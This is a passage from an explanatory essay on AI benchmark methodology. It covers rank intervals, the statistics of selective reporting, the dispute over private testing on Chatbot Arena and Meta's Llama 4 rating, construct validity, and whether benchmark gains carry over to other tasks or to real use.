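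The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, and its rank intervals are unreliable when models are truly tied. Drawing fewer tasks is meant to avoid this problem. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini found that when models were tied, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests.

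A rank interval also depends on what the analyst treats as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, the same scores gave overlapping intervals, and three models could each have been fourth. The second analysis is the better guide for someone who plans to use a model on a subject that MMLU doesn't cover.

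### Where more precision doesn't help

Adding tasks narrows the interval but doesn't correct a biased test. With the error-prone grader from earlier, a model that really does 90% of the tasks scores about 82%. The 95% interval runs from about 79% to 85% with 500 tasks and from 81.7% to 82.3% with 50,000, but both are centred about eight points too low. Leaked answers and a poor harness cause the same problem, because they shift the score in a consistent direction.

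Extra tasks also can't make up for a lack of variety in other conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks that had each used two or three harnesses. It estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means differences between scores reflect only lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with its harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models alone. On the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web, unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153.

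These estimates are rough because they come from so few harnesses, and Dan and colleagues found that well-made programming harnesses matter much less. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks is still a sensible remedy. Hardy and colleagues project that it would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The strongest models pose a different problem, because most tasks no longer distinguish between them. For example, two models might always solve the same 470 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, while one solves 18 of the remaining 30 and the other solves 15. Their scores would be 97.6% and 97.0%, with standard errors below one percentage point, but only those 30 tasks would provide information about the difference between the models. The higher-scoring model's success rate on tasks of that difficulty could be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. A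 shortage of long tasks similarly contributes to METR's wide intervals for the newest models.

The simple formula doesn't work for scores of 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 30 hard tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's success rate were known exactly. But a model with a 10% chance of solving each task would fail all 30 about 4% of the time, so the result can't rule out a success rate of nearly 10%.

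Adding hard tasks is the obvious solution, but it is difficult to predict which tasks will be hard for models. When NIST analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Hard tasks are also expensive to write and run.

A small benchmark gives noisy scores, however hard it is, once models solve some of its tasks and fail others. Some people think a few very hard tasks are enough because no model could solve them by guessing, and Wang agrees that one solution to an important open problem is convincing by itself. But a long run that ends in a pass or a fail yields very little information for what it costs. Wang suggests that small, hard benchmarks will probably need to get more information from each task, as human examiners do when they look at how a candidate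 reached an answer.

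## Selective testing and reporting

*Selective reporting* means publishing some results and leaving out others because of how they came out. If a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the best result, that score will probably be too high. An ordinary error bar doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as though the developer would have published the score however it came out. In psychology and medicine, a similar habit among researchers and journals is called publication bias.

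### What a developer can choose

Near the end of training, a developer often has several candidate versions of a model, each slightly better at different things, and can test them all before deciding which to release. It can also choose which benchmarks to include in the launch post, whether to report the score on all the tasks or a subset, which metric to use (such as one answer per question or a majority vote), and which rival models to show for comparison. With five versions, three metrics and four sets of rivals, it already has 60 possible comparisons to report.

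A developer can also time a release to follow a good result. On 14 November 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini reached the top of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. An OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini version took the lead back on the 21st. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) say a company is unlikely to take the lead twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once.

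Most of these choices are unavoidable, since a developer has to choose a version to release and can't report every score. They mislead readers when the developer makes them after seeing the results and doesn't say what it left out.

### How far the best score overshoots

Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions of a model. Their true score is θ, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The best score falls below a given level only if all N scores do, so the chance that the largest error is less than x standard errors is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single version. The average best score is then

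E(best) = θ + m · σ, with m = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. The value of m depends only on N:

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score over the true one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

On a 500-task benchmark where every version's true score is 80%, σ is 1.8 percentage points, so the best of ten scores would be 2.8 points too high on average. In practice the excess is smaller, because all ten versions are tested on the same tasks and their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If their results have a correlation of *r*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), which makes it 1.9 points at a correlation of 0.5.

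This gain is pure noise, and it disappears if the developer tests the winner again on fresh data. But versions usually differ in quality too, so picking the best score also tends to pick a better version. If τ is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, the winner's average lead over a typical version has two parts:

real gain = m · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

noise gain = m · σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With ten versions, a τ of 8 points and a σ of 6, the top-scoring version appears to be 15.4 points better than average, of which 9.9 points are real and 5.5 are noise.

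The real gain survives a retest, but it is only a gain on this particular test. The winning version may be better in general, or it may just suit the test, for example because voters like its cheerful tone. Finding out which requires trying the model on a different test, because more data from the same one can't settle it.

### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple win rate would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model *i* a strength πᵢ:

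P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them into ratings. A 400-point lead means ten times the strength. Leaving ties aside, a model should win 64% of its contests against a model rated 100 points lower, and 52% against one rated 17 points lower.

The method can rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other models connects them. It assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer breaks this assumption by entering several versions and publishing only the highest-rated one.

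### The Llama 4 that Meta ranked

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta's launch post gave an Arena rating of 1417, enough for second place, for "an experimental chat version" of the model, which was different from the version people could download.

LMArena, the organisation that ran the leaderboard, then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison reprinted, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released model came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

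The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in ratings, because many models were rated nearly equally. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, so those features explain at most part of its lead over the released version. Epoch AI ranked the released version 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time.

The rating behind this headline belonged to a different model, so more votes would not have corrected the headline. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview and adds that LeCun had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the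 first Llama. He may have been repeating what colleagues told him. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

### Twenty-seven private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested that Meta had tried many other versions first. Singh and colleagues combined data from several sources, covering two million Arena contests and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had 27 anonymous models and Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. LMArena gave developers their private results but published scores only for models that the public could use.

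Many of the paper's authors, including all three corresponding authors, work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and says the study began after the team noticed that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer contests than its commercial rivals. The conflict of interest is a reason to check the paper's interpretations carefully, but it doesn't make the counts wrong.

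To show what private testing can do, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their ratings differed by no more than ordinary noise. This is correct. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, so two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a developer that can pick the 1069 and discard the 1052 benefits from this noise. The experiment shows that such a benefit is possible, but one pair of ratings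 can't show how large it usually is. The formula for two equal versions puts it at about six points.

The 38-point gap between the two larger models is more than twice its standard error, so it is harder to explain by chance. It probably includes some real difference in what voters liked.

### How big was the advantage?

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of private testing, but this is the weakest part of their paper. In the May 2025 version, a summary says that testing ten model versions raises the best rating by about 100 points, while the main text says that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These figures are inconsistent because, by the formula above, the first requires ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27. LMArena replied that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew ratings,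 and that this choice determined the size of the boost. Neither figure therefore measures how much private testing raised ratings on the Arena.

LMArena estimates that the best of 50 versions would gain about 11 points with 3,000 votes, and less as new votes arrived. This is plausible, because the standard error after 3,000 votes is about six points for two evenly matched models with no ties, which would put the best of 50 equal versions about 14 points too high. A model with an 11-point lead wins fewer than 52% of contests, so users would be unlikely to notice the difference. The gain could still move a model up several places, because four models fell within the 17-point gap between Cohere's identical copies.

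The 11 points account only for noise. LMArena says that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that it is good to help developers find their best version. This defence is fair if the developer releases the version that won and the reader wants to know which model Arena's voters prefer, but it is weaker if the reader wants to know which model is better at accounting or programming. Llama 4's experimental version may really have been better at pleasing voters, in which case fresh votes would have confirmed its high rating.

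The two sides also disagree about whether the rules favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that only a few developers knew about, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use it, as far as capacity allowed. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Singh and colleagues count four for Cohere between January and March, all part of their experiment. Even if the policy was open to everyone, it could still have mostly helped the companies that knew how to use it. The published evidence shows that Meta tested far more versions than others on the main leaderboard, but not that LMArena refused anyone else.

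### Who gets the votes and prompts

Private testing also gives developers data on what users ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, whose developers had released more than the weights, together received 8.9%.

LMArena disputed the 8.8% figure for "open source" models and said open models accounted for 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about labels, because the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and the largest companies often have several of these models. This explains much of the inequality, but those companies still receive more data to train on.

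The data would be useful if next month's prompts resembled last month's, and some do. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025. They then gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training, but with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging the ArenaHard answers.

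| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's abstract describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of up to 112%. LMArena replied that this is not evidence about the Arena, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its ranking of models correlates very closely with the Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still exaggerate the gain of a model trained on similar prompts, perhaps because the model has learned a style that GPT-4o rates highly. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data can greatly improve performance on Arena-like prompts without improving it on MMLU. It doesn't show how many rating points a developer would gain, or that any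 company used the data this way.

### Arena's rules now

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish the score of every version tested, including private ones, and to limit how many each developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has done neither. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026, developers may still test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels. Arena gives them the results privately, and they may withdraw a version before the test is complete. By contrast, once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score.

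Arena has made other rules stricter. If a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score at launch, before the model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. This rule is meant to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from contests, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing although the official list had only 47.

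New votes reduce the noise gain, but how fast depends on whether Arena still counts the old ones. If it pools old and new votes, a model with 3,000 votes from before its developer selected it and 2,000 from afterwards keeps about 60% of the original bias. If it counts only the later votes, the bias is gone immediately. Arena can exclude old votes, and did so in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward, although its *Leaderboard Changelog* doesn't give the reason. Readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried, and new votes can't show whether the winner is better in general or just better at winning votes.

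### The benchmarks left out of launch posts

A developer can get a similar advantage by testing one model on many benchmarks and publishing only the most favorable results. Suppose two models are equally good on each of 20 benchmarks, and the measured difference on each benchmark has a standard error of 1.8 points. If one developer publishes the ten benchmarks on which its model compares best, that model will appear to lead by an average of about 1.4 points, and three times out of four it will come first on at least nine of the ten. A reader could mistake this for consistent evidence from ten separate tests. Real models also have different strengths, so choosing the benchmarks can produce much larger leads than noise alone.

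Developers can easily report results selectively when they announce a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines all 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared with only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter. A reader who wants to compare two new models may therefore find few benchmarks that both developers reported.

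Some of this variety is harmless. A model that edits images needs different tests from one that writes code, and 28.1% of the benchmarks first appeared during 2025, so earlier launch posts could not have used them. During the year, developers mentioned mathematics and coding tests less often and tests of agentic work more often, as their products changed. Baack and colleagues looked only at launch announcements, so they may have missed scores that developers published in longer technical documents. The counts show how hard comparison has become, but they can't show how often developers hid bad results.

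Developers don't seem to choose benchmarks mainly for their quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions of the benchmark that Baack and colleagues counted came after FutureHouse's estimate.

Some developers also write the tests. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, including ten from OpenAI. A company may know best what its customers need, but it can also design a test around its model's strengths. Paying for somebody else's benchmark raises a similar concern. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept this secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI's promise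 not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but readers should have known about the arrangement when they saw the 25% headline.

Developers also stop reporting scores on old benchmarks. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Developers have a good reason to drop these tests, since several leading models already score above 90% on MMLU and it no longer separates them. The reason could also be cost or marketing. A missing score doesn't show which reason applied, and it isn't evidence that the model did badly. But the Indian models in the study have their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, so dropping these tests makes it hard to tell how far they are behind GPT-5.6 and Claude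 Opus 5.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether published benchmarks make the leading developers' models look more capable than they are. It divided benchmarks into those on which at least one leading laboratory had published a score and those on which none had. It estimated each model's general ability separately from the two groups, then compared the gap between the estimates with the gaps that random groupings produced. The difference was not statistically significant, which is some evidence against a large, industry-wide bias toward tests that developers advertise. But the method counts a benchmark as published for every company once any one of them reports a score on it. If Google and OpenAI each published only the tests that suited their own models, the two biases could cancel out in the average. Detecting that would require a list of every benchmark each developer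 ran, including those it chose not to publish.

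## Whether the test measures the named ability

Even if a developer published every score it obtained, on fresh questions and with faultless grading, readers could still misunderstand what its model can do. A benchmark's name often refers to a broad ability, such as reasoning or common sense, but the benchmark is a limited set of questions. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the named ability. Every ability claim depends on construct validity, and so does a comparison claim if it says that one model is "better at reasoning" and not merely that it got more of these questions right.

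### An idea from psychology

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as sociability. A tester can check a bathroom scale against a known weight, but there is no known quantity of sociability to check a questionnaire against. Their solution, as Freiesleben (2026) explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, was to define a trait by its relations to other traits and to behaviour. A tester could then check whether the scores followed the pattern that the theory predicted.

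Two tests of the same ability should rank people similarly (*convergent validity*), and each should agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If scores on a maths benchmark correlate as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with scores on another maths benchmark, they are poor evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

Messick's two reasons for distrusting a score also apply to AI benchmarks. The test may be too narrow, or it may partly measure something else. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for about 70,000 questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. When they searched for tasks on writing a function in Python, an AI judge rated 86.7% of the results relevant, compared with 10.0% for Go, another programming language. These percentages describe search results, not the exact make-up of any benchmark,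 but they suggest that a high score for "writing functions" mostly measures Python skill.

A test can also be narrow in less obvious ways. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that the mathematics competition AIME is taken without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A good AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. A test can also measure something beyond the named ability, often because of its answer format. About a fifth of the benchmarks reviewed in the paper require a structured format such as JSON, and a model that knows the answer may still get the format wrong.

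### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Exams written for people involve a further assumption. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The score was 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez took the same score and compared it with other groups of people:

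| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90th | not estimated |
| Illinois candidates, July | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Many people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July, so it is easier to beat 90% of them than 90% of July test-takers. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original graders marked its essays.

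Even if the percentile were correct, the score might not mean the same for a model as for a person. A bar exam can be fairly short because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who writes a sound answer on contract law has usually been to law school, and can probably also read a long file, remember a client's instructions and ask about a missing fact. The exam tests little of this directly, but these abilities tend to go together in people. Nobody had shown that they did in GPT-4. Its score was good evidence that it could answer bar exam questions, but much weaker evidence that it could do a lawyer's job.

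### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues investigated how often benchmark designers deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered 21 questions about the ability it claimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the evidence for its claims.

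Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from easily obtained data. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

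These figures describe what the papers contain, which is not quite the same as how good the tests are. A benchmark may be valid even if its designers never argued that it was, and a paper with a weak argument still counts towards the 53.4%. The answers also required judgement. Two experts read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified.

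Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the ability.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent it.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the test is valid.

They apply this list to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and judge it a generally valid test of school maths. They are less satisfied with it as a test of "logical reasoning". To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to understand the text, work out the steps and do the arithmetic. A single score doesn't separate these skills, but an analysis of errors could. If most wrong answers came from slips in arithmetic, a low score would not be evidence of poor reasoning.

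### What would count as "reasoning"?

Researchers disagree about what would justify using a word like "reasoning" for a model. Freiesleben wants benchmark designers to begin with a theory of how abilities relate to one another and to concrete tasks. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a *nomological network*. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which treats reasoning as a broad ability that covers narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence, solving a syllogism and planning several steps ahead.

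A designer would build a benchmark for each narrow task, check it against an independent benchmark for the same task, and combine the results into a weighted average. Finally, the designer would compare that average with scores for other abilities. A reasoning average, for example, should correlate positively with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores.

This approach would stop designers from calling one set of puzzles a reasoning benchmark, and it keeps "reasoning" close to what readers take it to mean. Its weakness is that the theory describes people. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which could mean that the tests are bad or that the theory doesn't fit models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI benchmarks are much less mature than psychological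 tests.

Some evidence counts against the theory, however. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities from the same theory but could not find an acceptable fit. If researchers always blamed the tests for such failures, no result could count against the theory.

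Kearns prefers to let the abilities emerge from the scores, using a *factor model*:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores on all the tests, and f is the model's levels on a few unobserved abilities, called factors. L measures how strongly each test is linked to each factor, and e is error. A program searches for the factors that best explain why scores on some tests rise and fall together.

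Kearns applied this method to 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. No factor corresponded neatly to reasoning. In Kearns's preferred version, logical deduction and spotting fallacies shared a factor with recognizing sarcasm, while keeping track of shuffled objects belonged mainly to another. This is some evidence that "reasoning" is not a single ability in these models. But the method can find patterns only among the tests included, and a researcher still has to decide what each factor means.

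Another response is to do without constructs. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), treats model rankings as the main product of benchmarks. On this view, whether a benchmark is called a reasoning test matters less than whether the same models would do best on a similar benchmark. ImageNet met this standard when researchers rebuilt it and the order of the models stayed the same.

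Benchmarks that share a label are often less alike than the two versions of ImageNet. Diddee and colleagues note that one reasoning test consists of science questions, while in another, models look for inconsistencies in a story. They ranked eight models on established benchmarks, then ranked them again on questions their search tool had found for the same topic or skill. Some rankings agreed well and others reversed. The top models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism fell nearly to the bottom on text-completion questions.

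A buyer whose tasks closely resemble the test can rely on its ranking of models without making a claim about a construct, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Anyone who expects the ranking to hold on different tasks is making such a claim, and needs a reason to think those tasks require the same ability.

### One general ability

Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses this pattern to give each model a single capability number:

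score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Setting D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, fixes the scale. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 predicts a WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5's capability of 2.65 predicts 93%.

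The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained an average of 71% of the variation. The capability number also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for the median benchmark.

A single number hides specialization, though. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The number also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although no model has changed.

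Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar pattern in newer models. Zhu used scores from Artificial Analysis's July 2026 leaderboard for 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had been tested on all 12 benchmarks in the study. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

This doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, reading scores would rise with running speed, because older children are better at both. A model's size and release date may play the same role as a child's age. In Kearns's data, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tests shared, and model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the differences on the main factor. When Zhu adjusted for release date, that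 factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include no fall.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion caused by model size. When Kearns controlled for size, the general factor split into three large factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. But that analysis also replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one. Without the control for size, the S-shaped relationship produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve seems to explain the split better than model size does. A similar change had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, raising the main factor's share to 91.8%.

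Factor analysis is a poor way to settle how many abilities models have, because the answer depends so much on the method. A much safer conclusion is that a single number predicts most scores across models that differ widely in size and age. That number will usually be less helpful for choosing between two competing models released in the same month.

### Whether economic benchmarks add anything

Zhu mainly asked whether tests based on paid work measure something that other tests miss. Four of the 12 benchmarks were based on paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two simulations of customer service. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data, and by those criteria the four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

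Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77.1% of the variation, while three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement was statistically reliable with the linear methods that predicted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the gain wasn't specific to economic tests.

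The evidence for a separate economic ability is therefore thin, although 96 configurations is a small sample for detecting one. The 11 predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, so the study doesn't show how well academic tests alone would have done. A buyer may still learn something from a GDPval score, because the simple average left more than a fifth of the variation unexplained. Some of that is noise, but some may reflect skills that the other tests missed. None of these comparisons involved outcomes in real work.

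### Whether commonsense scores carry over

If a benchmark measures common sense, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that need common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 open-weight models, none of them recent, from six families on four popular commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as working out what a character wrongly believes.

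To see whether the benchmarks helped prediction, Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth. They started with model size and scores on three tests of other abilities, then added the commonsense scores. This clearly improved predictions for two tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether a series of physical events is plausible. Predictions for a third task, about what a sentence takes for granted, improved less but consistently. For recognizing types of sarcasm and speakers' emotions, every version of the formula did worse than guessing the average score.

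The benchmarks' names were a poor guide to which other tasks their scores would predict. Overall, a benchmark correlated less strongly with tasks from its own domain, such as social or physical reasoning, than with tasks from other domains. Models also moved six places in the rankings on average between a commonsense benchmark and another task, and the top three models on each typically had about one model in common.

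The small size of the tasks may explain some of these failures. The emotion task had only 31 questions, so the standard error of a model's score could be as high as nine percentage points. That much noise would weaken a correlation even if both tests measured the same ability. No correlation remained statistically significant after Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on the other tests, but with only 23 models, a correlation would have had to be very strong to remain significant.

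Corrected or reworded versions of the four benchmarks predicted the other tasks no better than the originals did. WinoGrande had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but a paraphrased version had only 0.35. Repairing faulty questions can make scores more accurate, but designers still need to check whether the repaired test better measures the ability it is named for.

### Whether SWE-bench gains carry over

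Training can raise a score on one test without raising scores on related ones. Shibaev and colleagues examined seven public Qwen models that other developers had trained further on records of software agents fixing bugs. Those developers reported that the extra training raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 percentage points. Shibaev and colleagues then compared each model with its original on four other tests. Three of these used code from Django, the main source of SWE-bench Verified, so any wider improvement should have been easier to find there.

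| Test | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0 |
| Writing a Django method from a description | 6 | 1 |
| Completing a half-written Django method | 1 | 6 |
| Repairing a broken Django method | 1 | 6 |
| LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) | 2 | 5 |

Many of the changes were only a few points, and each model had a single attempt at each task, so chance could explain a good number of them. The gains in writing methods look consistent, but four of the six models started from the same original. If that original scored low by chance, all four would appear to have improved. Some of the losses were too large to be noise. OpenHands LM rose from 7.0% to 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 13.9% on repairing methods, perhaps partly because it sometimes failed to follow the instructions.

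Models take SWE-bench in a harness, but Shibaev and colleagues ran their own tests without one, which may explain part of the pattern. The extra training may mainly have taught the models to work in a harness. That skill is useful to a customer with a similar harness, but it is narrower than the "coding ability" people often infer from the score.

Shibaev and colleagues got a similar result when they trained two Qwen models on one type of Django task at a time. Scores on the type used in training rose in all six experiments, but scores on the other tests fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. The models were small and their training was narrow, so the results don't show that gains by leading models are equally narrow. Developers train leading models on many kinds of task and usually report improvements on many benchmarks.

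Even without special training, a model that scores higher on SWE-bench can be worse at another coding task. Qwen3-32B scored 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 7.0%. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was better at completing half-written methods, scoring 60.2% to Qwen3-32B's 43.5%, so it would have been the better choice for a team that wanted an autocomplete tool.

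## Whether scores predict performance in use

A company that buys a coding model wants its own bugs fixed. A benchmark's *predictive validity* is how well its scores predict outcomes measured outside the test, such as whether a project accepts a patch. Measuring it directly requires scores and real outcomes for many models, and few researchers have both. Most of the evidence instead comes from studies of a few models in real work, usually programming.

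### What changes outside the test

A SWE-bench task comes with a bug report that people have screened for clarity and a set of hidden tests that determine whether the fix works. In everyday software work, the person requesting a change may not know exactly what they want, and the developer has to help them work it out. The relevant facts may be spread over a million lines of code or exist only in a colleague's memory. Other people will have to read and maintain the code, so style, documentation and simplicity also matter, and hidden tests rarely check these.

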